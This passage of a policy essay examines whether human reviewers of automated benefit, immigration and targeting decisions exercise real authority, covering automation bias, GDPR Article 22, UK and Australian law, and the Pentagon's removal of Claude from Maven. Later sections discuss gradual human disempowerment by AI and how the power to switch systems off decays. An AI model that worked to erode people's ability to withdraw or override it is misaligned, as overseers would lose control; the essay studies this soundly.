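The usual remedy is to make reviewers answer for their decisions, and some evidence supports it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. But accountability to voters had a different effect on bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk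 defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants committed misconduct.

Voters hear about defendants who commit crimes after release, but seldom about those jailed for no reason. A benefits office has a similar imbalance if its auditors look only for overpayments. It could correct this by auditing refusals too, so that approving Marsh's refusal would also carry some risk for the caseworker.

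### Forms that ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its staff should consider for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Training materials mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK.

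The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that staff can accept or reject each IPIC recommendation and have no targets for either. It also said the tool isn't trained on data, so it appears to be a rule-based system. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for some of the people affected say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC in August 2025.

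There seem to be no published figures on how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations, so the charge of rubber-stamping is an inference from the design of the form. The inference is reasonable, because Polish job counsellors also had to justify every change and rarely made one. If a caseworker has 90 seconds per claim and needs three minutes to write a justification, each override takes up the time for two other claims.

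The Home Office could reasonably defend asking for reasons, though. Most of the bail judges made things worse when they overrode the algorithm, and a written reason lets a manager see whether an official relied on something relevant. But the form creates extra work only for officials who disagree with the algorithm. If an office asked for a sentence of explanation either way, officials would soon have a stock phrase for acceptances. It might work better to ask for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances, chosen after the official has clicked, and to give officials as long to correct an acceptance as a rejection. Nobody seems to have tested either version.

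### Explanations

Agencies often promise that their systems will explain their outputs, but explanations can make people rely on a system more. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Both findings come from research on people summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies ideas about human over-reliance to language models that check software.

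Marsh's caseworker can check an explanation in a minute if it reads "Refuse: May earnings of $2,100 exceed the limit" and links to the payslip. If the software instead listed the 12 factors behind a risk score of 0.83, with a weight for each, the caseworker would have more to read and no easy way to tell whether any of it was wrong.

Even an explanation that people understand may not change what they do. In an experiment described by the research institute ZEW (2023), participants took advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation helped more of them identify the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. The Parliament Magazine reports what may be the same experiment, and says people didn't learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds. They may have known that the advice was bad without knowing the right answer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study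 also saw how much the AI marked each applicant up or down for gender and nationality, but followed the discriminatory advice anyway.

Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased diagnostic advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this.

Language models add a new difficulty because they can attach a citation to wrong advice. When the 46 physicians had the right answer and the model advised a wrong one, they kept their answer 92 per cent of the time if they judged that the model's citation didn't support the advice, but only 35 per cent of the time if they judged that it did. Because these were the physicians' own judgments, some may have considered a citation supportive because the advice had already persuaded them. Still, officials should probably be more wary of a draft refusal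 when it quotes a section of the statute, since the section may be real but irrelevant to the claimant.

### Deciding before seeing the output

The remedy with the best record is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Intuitively, a caseworker who sees the software's refusal first only has to find it plausible, but if she has already read Marsh's records and written "eligible", she has to explain to herself why the software disagrees.

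Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the advice can still be swayed by it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all answered first, but changed their minds in nearly a quarter of cases. The physicians gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. A first judgement also preserves any prejudices the reviewer brings to the case, which matters if officials mostly follow advice they agree with.

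Whether reviewers consult the algorithm before or after forming their own judgment may affect their independence more than their accuracy. In a 2026 medical trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. They did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

For a benefits office, the main objection is that it saves almost no time on a claim if the caseworker has to do the whole job before looking at the software's answer. The office could limit the rule to the decisions that do the most damage when they are wrong. In the hypothetical office that refuses 1,000 claims a month, spending 15 minutes on a first judgement of each would take 250 hours a month, which is less than the work of two full-time caseworkers.

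## When the law counts an approval as a human decision

Whether a refusal legally counts as an official's decision affects what the claimant can find out about it, how she can challenge it and sometimes whether it is valid. Courts and regulators use several tests, and the same approval can pass one and fail another.

Suppose the software's refusal of Helen Marsh's benefit claim goes to Peter Doyle, an invented official who approves 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. Doyle can replace any refusal with an award, but his screen shows only a name, the word "refuse" and a button. He can't open the payroll records or find out why the software refused the claim.

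### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so Marsh's protection depends on whether Doyle's click means the decision was not "solely" automated.

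Joint guidelines from the EU's national privacy regulators, quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, say human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Doyle has the authority but not the data, so the refusal is probably still solely automated.

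That wouldn't necessarily make it unlawful. Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefits office would normally need such a law. Without one, the office would be in breach even if Marsh never complained, because the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

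The Court took that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. It gave her only an outline and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" and worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The duty to explain would then fall only on the bank, which would not know the reasons for the score.

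By the same reasoning, the software's output could be the decision about Marsh even if Doyle's approval counted as human involvement. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the benefits office runs the software and employs Doyle. Marsh can ask the office to explain itself, so a court would have less reason to extend the ruling to her case.

The ruling also makes reviewers who honestly agree with the system look suspicious. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. If low scores reliably identify people who can't repay, a loan officer who studies every file will also refuse almost all low-scoring applicants. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) has the same problem, because it proposes that reviewers depart from the system often enough to prove they can.

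The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a more practical approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. This approach would help Marsh, who cannot find out what Doyle did, because the office would have to produce the evidence, and its own records would show 300 approvals a day.

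The Dutch regulator has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for failing to tell them about those decisions. Hennis reports that the case began with 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing and says people are involved in these decisions today.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The change would do little for Doyle's office, which has no contract with Marsh, and it wouldn't affect whether his approval counts as a human decision. The EU had not loosened its restrictions on automated recruitment by May 2026, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). In October, Rijo's *Explaining automated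 decision-making* (2026) still described Article 22 as restricting decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

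The Act also allows many more solely automated decisions, as long as people can get information about them, challenge them and ask for a human to intervene. An agency therefore has less to gain from a token reviewer than under the EU rule, because a reviewer who counts as meaningful would often only free it from these safeguards, not from a prohibition. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

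In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, says a reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Doyle meets only the requirement for authority. The ICO expects such a review for every decision, so thoroughly checking every tenth refusal wouldn't fix the office's problem.

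People who design a system or enter data into it don't count either. Under this guidance, however skilfully an Australian aged care assessor filled in the questionnaire, the resulting funding level wouldn't be a human decision if nobody could change it afterwards.

The ICO had earlier said that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO added that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. A reviewer who agreed for good reasons can pass this test.

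But the draft guidance has a potentially large gap. The ICO says a system makes a "decision" only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it just applies a rule that a human has already set. Its example is a shop's software rejecting a type of payment card. If Marsh's office had a rule to refuse anyone with one month's earnings above the limit, it could argue that a human made the decision when writing the rule. Robodebt's income averaging was also a rule that people had set. The ICO lists benefit refusals among decisions with legal effects, but its example of an automated benefits decision involves profiling. The ICO should make clear whether its definition covers a fixed rule that can take away someone's income.

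The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter test. In its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, it wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Doyle would fail for lack of information. A caseworker who read all of Marsh's records but saw "refuse" first might also fail, depending on how strictly the test was applied.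 Reviewers would be most likely to pass if they decided before seeing the output.

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, writes that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended that the government use its existing powers under data protection law to clarify the test, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

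### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are generally high-risk. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

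A system that shows Doyle only the word "refuse" would probably breach Article 14, because he can't interpret an output without reasons. But the breach wouldn't determine whether he or the software had decided Marsh's claim. The Act also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't apply if a fixed rule about income had produced the refusal.

The EU has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

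The office could easily train Doyle about automation bias and then blame him for approving Marsh's refusal, even though he would still have no way of seeing the overdue wages. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against this kind of scapegoating. It argues that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements for human involvement that may not achieve what lawmakers want, and that failures are often outside the human's control.

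### Older rules about officials

Long before governments used computers, courts had rules about officials who let others make their decisions. In Britain and Australia, an official who has discretion over a decision must not let someone else dictate it. *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) concerned a company that wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to reject such applications unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The English High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

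If the law asks whether Marsh made reasonable efforts to find work, and Doyle treats the software's answer as binding, a court could reason in the same way. The rule would be harder to use against an income limit, which leaves Doyle no discretion. There, Marsh would do better to argue that the office got the law or her earnings wrong. She would also struggle to prove dictation, since nobody has told Doyle that he must agree with the software.

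In the United States, *Morgan v United States* (1936) concerned the rates that livestock dealers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The dealers alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the rates without hearing or reading their evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary had to consider the evidence before deciding, though subordinates could sift and analyse it and he didn't have to sit through the hearing. By that standard, software could perhaps prepare a summary for Doyle, but if he sees neither a summary nor the records, he hasn't considered the evidence.

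The rule is hard to enforce. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said the dealers should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. Marsh might have a better chance with a computer log, because it could show that Doyle never had access to her records, and no one would have to ask him what he was thinking.

Australia's Federal Court considered whether a decision requires thought in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer received a letter saying that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, interest included, and he paid it. The tax office then pursued him for more interest, explaining that an official had produced the letter by entering figures into a computer template and had not intended it as a decision to waive the interest. Two of the three judges held that there had been no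 such decision, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act. The third, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the law had to adapt to automation and that an agency should not be able to disown what looked like its decision.

Doyle would probably pass the majority's test, because he chooses to click "approve" and the office sends a letter. The test requires some thought, but not about Marsh's earnings. If he failed it, Marsh could be worse off, because she might have no decision to appeal.

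Australian law often avoids the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Social security law does this for programs that the head of the department has arranged to use, and migration law has a similar provision. These provisions are needed because the *Carltona* principle doesn't obviously extend to software. Under such a provision, the office could refuse Marsh without involving Doyle, but it would still need evidence for the refusal. The debts Robodebt calculated by averaging income were unlawful because they lacked that kind of support.

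Australia's Attorney-General's Department consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024 and early 2025, but Parliament had not passed one by April 2026. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially contributes to. Marsh could learn from such a policy that software was involved, but not whether anyone had checked its output.

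The tests differ more clearly when applied to other officials as well. The table shows whether an approval would probably count as an adequate human decision if each test applied:

| Test | Doyle, who can't see the reasons | Aged care delegate, who can't change the level | Careful official who nearly always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | No | No | Yes |
| SCHUFA | Probably not | No | Possibly not |
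| UK draft guidance | No | No | Yes |
| Joint Committee's proposal | No | No | Yes, if the official forms an independent view |
| *Morgan* | No | Yes, if the delegate considers the evidence | Yes |
| *Pintarich* | Probably | Probably | Yes |

Doyle's managers could fix most of his failures by giving him the records and time to read them. The aged care delegate would first need the legal change the Ombudsman has called for.

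### Green's case against relying on reviewers

An official who passes all these tests may still be bad at finding mistakes. Ben Green bases his argument on this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that a human have the final say, and others require the human's involvement to be meaningful.

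Green argues that the policies have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, by requiring oversight anyway, the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. If critics say that the benefits software treats overdue wages as a pay rise, the office can reply that Doyle checks every refusal. The office has less reason to fix the software, and it can blame Doyle when a mistake gets through. On this view, an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because people would question an openly automated system more closely.

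He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it uses the system. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it through a democratic process.

For Doyle's office, the evidence could come from a trial on 1,000 old refusals, 50 of them known to be wrong. In an invented example, officials working as Doyle does catch two mistakes and wrongly override five correct refusals, leaving 53 mistakes. With the records and five minutes per claim, they catch 35 and wrongly override five, leaving 20. At five minutes each, 300 refusals take 25 hours, so the office needs just over three officials a day instead of one, and it can't claim that Doyle is a safeguard if it won't pay for them.

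Green's proposal also has drawbacks. If officials working without the software would have got 80 of the 1,000 claims wrong, blocking the software because Doyle adds nothing would leave more people with the wrong result. The office should be free to argue for the software on its own record, without pretending that Doyle improves it. A trial before launch can't show how carefully officials will check the software's output after two years of using a system that is usually right, so the office would have to repeat the trial. Green's first point is weaker for factual checks, such as reading a payslip, than for predictions.

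*How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes using human experts only on appeal, so that they spend their time on a limited number of cases. This would be cheaper than hiring three reviewers like Doyle, and it would make it clearer that the algorithm makes the first decision. But no human would review the cases of people who don't appeal.

### Different jobs for the human

The most useful reply to Green is that catching mistakes isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles. A human may correct the system, take over when it fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, or bear responsibility. Humans may also stand in for other people and their values, slow the process down, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or help people deal with the system. Someone who rarely spots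 an error could still perform several of these roles well.

Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's scepticism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect to get the strengths of both. The combination can instead create new problems, such as a poor handover between software and official. They treat the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of how not to regulate, and recommend learning from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators deal with the whole system. Unlike Green, they take no collective position on whether governments should hand over particular decisions to algorithms.

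The list also helps identify a job that has no purpose. Doyle can't correct errors he can't see or give reasons he doesn't know. Marsh never meets him, so he does little for her dignity. He slows each refusal by 96 seconds. He can take the blame, but blaming him would be unfair. If the office wants him to catch mistakes, it has to show him the records. If it wants somebody to explain the refusal to Marsh and hear her side, it should give him the reasons and have him phone her before the letter goes out. She could then tell him about the overdue wages.

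## Whether a machine without aims can rule through officials

If Peter Doyle doesn't really decide the 300 refusals he approves each day, it is tempting to say that the software decides them. Benefits software doesn't want power over anyone. But it might still have power if officials sign whatever it produces. The argument goes like this:

1. In these cases, the reviewers lacked real authority.
2. Whatever settled the outcome in their place held that authority.
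3. The system's output settled the outcome.
4. Holding real authority requires no intention.

So the reviewers were figureheads for a machine that did not seek power.

The claim that reviewers act as figureheads holds for only some of the officials. It fits the aged care delegates, the Robodebt officers who had to rely on tax office figures and, if the Israeli witnesses are right, the officers who approved names from Lavender. The main phase of Robodebt had no reviewers. The Dutch officials often cleared the parents the model had picked, so the model determined whom they investigated but not what they concluded.

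### Deciding by coin toss

Suppose Doyle's office replaces the software with a coin, and he always pays the claimant on heads and refuses on tails. The coin determines the outcome of every case, since Helen Marsh would have got her money if it had landed heads. But it would be odd to say that the coin rules over claimants, so a thing can determine an outcome without having authority.

One explanation is that the coin doesn't intend anything. Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects, so by his definition neither a coin nor benefits software can have power. A simpler explanation is that the coin's result has nothing to do with Marsh. A thermostat has no intentions either, but it controls a room's temperature, in the engineering sense, by switching the heating on when the room gets cold. The software is more like the thermostat, because it refused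 Marsh based on her wages in May and would have paid her if her employer had paid on time.

So the coin example doesn't prove that control requires intention. Still, if two people argue about how warm the office should be, the one who can reach the dial wins, and nobody counts the thermostat as a party to the argument. Intention also matters in practice, because a machine without aims keeps its influence only while people leave it in place. If somebody turns a thermostat off, it doesn't look for another way to heat the room. When the Australian government stopped raising debts on averaged income, the software didn't try to carry on.

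The coin also shows that authority over a case can be missing altogether. If a minister orders Doyle to decide claims by tossing a coin, she controls how claims are decided, but neither she, Doyle nor anyone else can make the office refuse Marsh in particular. Doyle is a figurehead, yet nobody has real authority over Marsh's case. This contradicts the argument's assumption that if the reviewer doesn't have real authority over a case, something else must.

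### Who could change or stop each system

In each of the main cases, people above the reviewers could reach the dial:

| System | Who could change or stop it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Ministers | Stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019 |
| Dutch risk model | The benefits service | Stopped using it in November 2019 |
| Aged care algorithm | The government, which wrote the Rules | Kept it and announced new review routes |
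| Lavender | The army's commanders | Let officers adopt its lists, according to the officers |

This is strong evidence that the reviewers were a front for other people. Colleen Taylor's complaint that officers had to ignore evidence was about instructions that came from her department, not from the software. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* makes a similar point about control, arguing that before anyone deploys a system, somebody must have the power to suspend it and must accept responsibility when it goes wrong.

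In a well-known account of automated government, the people who build the systems hold the authority. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes large agencies whose front-line officials once had ample discretion over individual clients. In some of these agencies, such officials have vanished, and "system analysts and software designers are the key actors". On this account, whoever decided that one month above the limit was a ground for refusal exercised the discretion that Marsh's caseworker would once have had.

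This seems right about where the discretion went, but designers don't always keep control of what they design, as Lynda Henderson found with the aged care questionnaire. In Robodebt, policy officials proposed the averaging, so the people who wrote the code had less to do with the scheme's main defect than Bovens and Zouridis's phrase suggests.

### When nobody chose the rule

Learned systems are harder to fit into this account. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extend it to organisations that use data science to decide where to intervene. In these organisations, it is possible that nobody chose the rule in detail. Developers of the Dutch model chose its indicators, and training determined how it used them. There is no sign that anybody wanted the discriminatory effect of the "age-BSN" indicator, and nobody could decide whether to keep that effect until somebody had measured it.

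That is a gap in human authority, but a limited one. The service decided how many families to check and could have removed any indicator. It could also have tested which families the model selected. An employer of 50 caseworkers doesn't choose each of their decisions either, but we still hold the employer responsible for training them and reviewing their work.

A second reply to the view that people higher up were in charge is that they may not have known what they were in charge of. The four conditions apply to ministers as well as caseworkers. The Cabinet committee approved Robodebt from a submission that left out averaging, which put it in much the same position as a caseworker who can override a refusal but can't open the payroll records. In aged care, the Ombudsman doubted that the department understood parts of its own legal framework, and a minister who relies on that department is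 unlikely to understand them better.

But ministers can find out what they don't know by asking for legal advice, ordering an audit or delaying a program until somebody explains it, whereas Doyle has only 96 seconds and nobody to ask. In Robodebt, officials such as Mark Withnell, who misled colleagues over the Cabinet submission, also caused much of the ignorance. If the ministers were figureheads on this point, they were figureheads for people like Withnell, who, unlike a machine, had aims.

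### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held responsible, and called it "rule by Nobody". She thought it could be the worst form of tyranny, because no one is left to answer for what the government does. Her account does not depend on a machine or on anyone at the top having planned the result.

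Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody" describes Robodebt well from the side of the recipients, who struggled to reach anyone who could explain their debts. But it is a poor guide to who had control. Once the Royal Commission had the documents, it could trace the scheme through named officials and particular decisions. Arendt might fairly reply that this took years and that none of the officials was prosecuted over it. Still, officials had been in control, even though the recipients couldn't identify them.

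In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) avoids the problem of who holds power by asking whether the decisions are legitimate. He defines an algocracy as a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He models his argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that even if the experts would decide better, other people may reasonably refuse to accept decisions made on grounds they can't assess. For Danaher, secrecy is only part of the problem, because people may not be able to understand an algorithm even after an agency has published it. He considers resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, and doubts that either would work without giving up other things we value.

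His distinction is useful because the two faults have different remedies. Robodebt's averaging was hidden, but anyone can follow it after seeing a worked example, so publishing the method early could have exposed the scheme. Even if the department published every regression equation in the aged care algorithm, Joan Ellis would still struggle to argue that the weight on one of her answers was too low. An expert could perhaps help her, as experts already help people with tax law and medicine, so a decision may be legitimate even if the person affected can't follow it herself.

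In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, and the system and the organisation behind it appear sound. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that the focus on the pilots' mistakes drew attention away from the automation that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

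Doyle is in this position, since his name is on every refusal. But organisations can also protect themselves by blaming the machine. If the office told Marsh that "the algorithm" had refused her, it would shield both Doyle and the manager who decided not to show him the payroll records. The figurehead argument has the same weakness when used as a political slogan, because talk of machine rule tends to excuse the people who bought the machine. Elish's pattern doesn't fit every case, either. The Robodebt inquiries criticised ministers and senior officials, and largely spared the staff who handled the calls.

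### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their institutions "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work, so they have to keep the people who do it fed, educated and more or less cooperative.

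If machines did the work, a state could live mainly on taxes from AI profits, and it would then have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gained from replacing people could use the money to influence the law, which would make replacing people easier still. Managers who insisted on keeping humans involved would lose out to competitors who didn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent.

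This theory avoids the coin objection because it claims only that people lose authority, not that machines hold it. Robodebt is a limited and mixed example. Automation removed the officers who could drop a case, which made it easier to raise false debts. But the law restrained the government more than its dependence on staff did. Staff such as Taylor objected without effect while they were still handling the files, and it took legal advice and a court case to end the scheme.

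Competitive pressure also varies. An army that takes an hour to decide on a target may fear an enemy that takes a minute. A benefits office has no rival, so employing three reviewers instead of one would raise its costs but not put it out of business.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' account and a related one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But governments do interrupt their systems. Australia, the Netherlands and Poland each scrapped one of those described here, and the software did not resist. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that an agency that drops one system usually buys another, and that a government might one day find it too costly to do without any.

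### Removing Claude from Maven

The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's language model Claude from its systems partly tests that answer. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave his department six months to do so. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was part of Maven, the platform that recommended targets.

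Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Maven also contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report published by CNA, quoted a source who said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

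Some staff didn't want to make the change at all. Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times (2026), found people "slow-rolling" it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The head of a contracting firm estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

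An anonymous source told The Washington Post that commanders depended on the system so heavily that the government would use its powers to keep it if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordered the military to stop using it. The link blog skybrian-links quotes the passage. The claim rests on one source, but it suggests that officials would use the force of law to keep a machine that was doing nothing to stay in use.

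The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reported the same confirmation from a spokesperson.

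Accounts differ on when the Pentagon moved its classified work off Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use in the last days before the October statement, including in operations against Iran. Perhaps the main workflows had moved and some analysts had kept their access. In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*), a narrower claim than the October one.

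In September, an appeals court upheld one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A judge in California had earlier ruled against the other. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

So the government could still withdraw a system it depended on a good deal, even in the middle of a war. The same seven months also reasonably support the more cautious lesson drawn by Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, that these tools "are not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

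But the Pentagon kept using AI models after it removed a supplier. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May it had agreements to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Maven had also continued after losing an earlier supplier. Google, its original AI contractor, declined to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018, according to Newsmax.

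Continuing to choose targets without any language model would have been a harder test. Newsmax cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Without a model, the military would probably have needed many more analysts to keep up that pace, or would have had to strike less. Michael called relying on one model a mistake and wants several. Having several makes it easier to drop any one of them, but the military may find it harder to work without any, since there will be a model for every task.

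### How the power to withdraw can decay

Some systems are easy to switch off because the agency can do less. When Australia stopped averaging, it raised fewer debts. The Dutch benefits service stopped using its model when it moved the staff to other work. The aged care algorithm is harder to switch off because the government has to give every eligible person a funding level. Without it, somebody would have to set those levels, and assessors haven't been allowed to do that since the program began.

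Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Suppose Marsh's office has 40 caseworkers who can decide a claim without the software. Each year 15 per cent of them leave, and the office trains their replacements only to review the software's outputs. After five years about 18 of the original 40 remain, and after ten years about eight. The manager still has the legal power to switch off the software, but doing so in the tenth year would mean months of retraining while claimants waited for money. She would probably put up with faults that would have made her switch it off in the first year.

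The office could slow this down with fairly little effort by having each caseworker decide a few claims a week from the records alone. It would also learn how often caseworkers disagreed with the software. But an office can easily encourage the opposite habit. One defence official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

### If the system had aims

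There seems to be no direct evidence on whether officials who are used to approving a system's decisions would keep doing so if the system had aims of its own. Any answer is an inference from how officials treat systems without aims.

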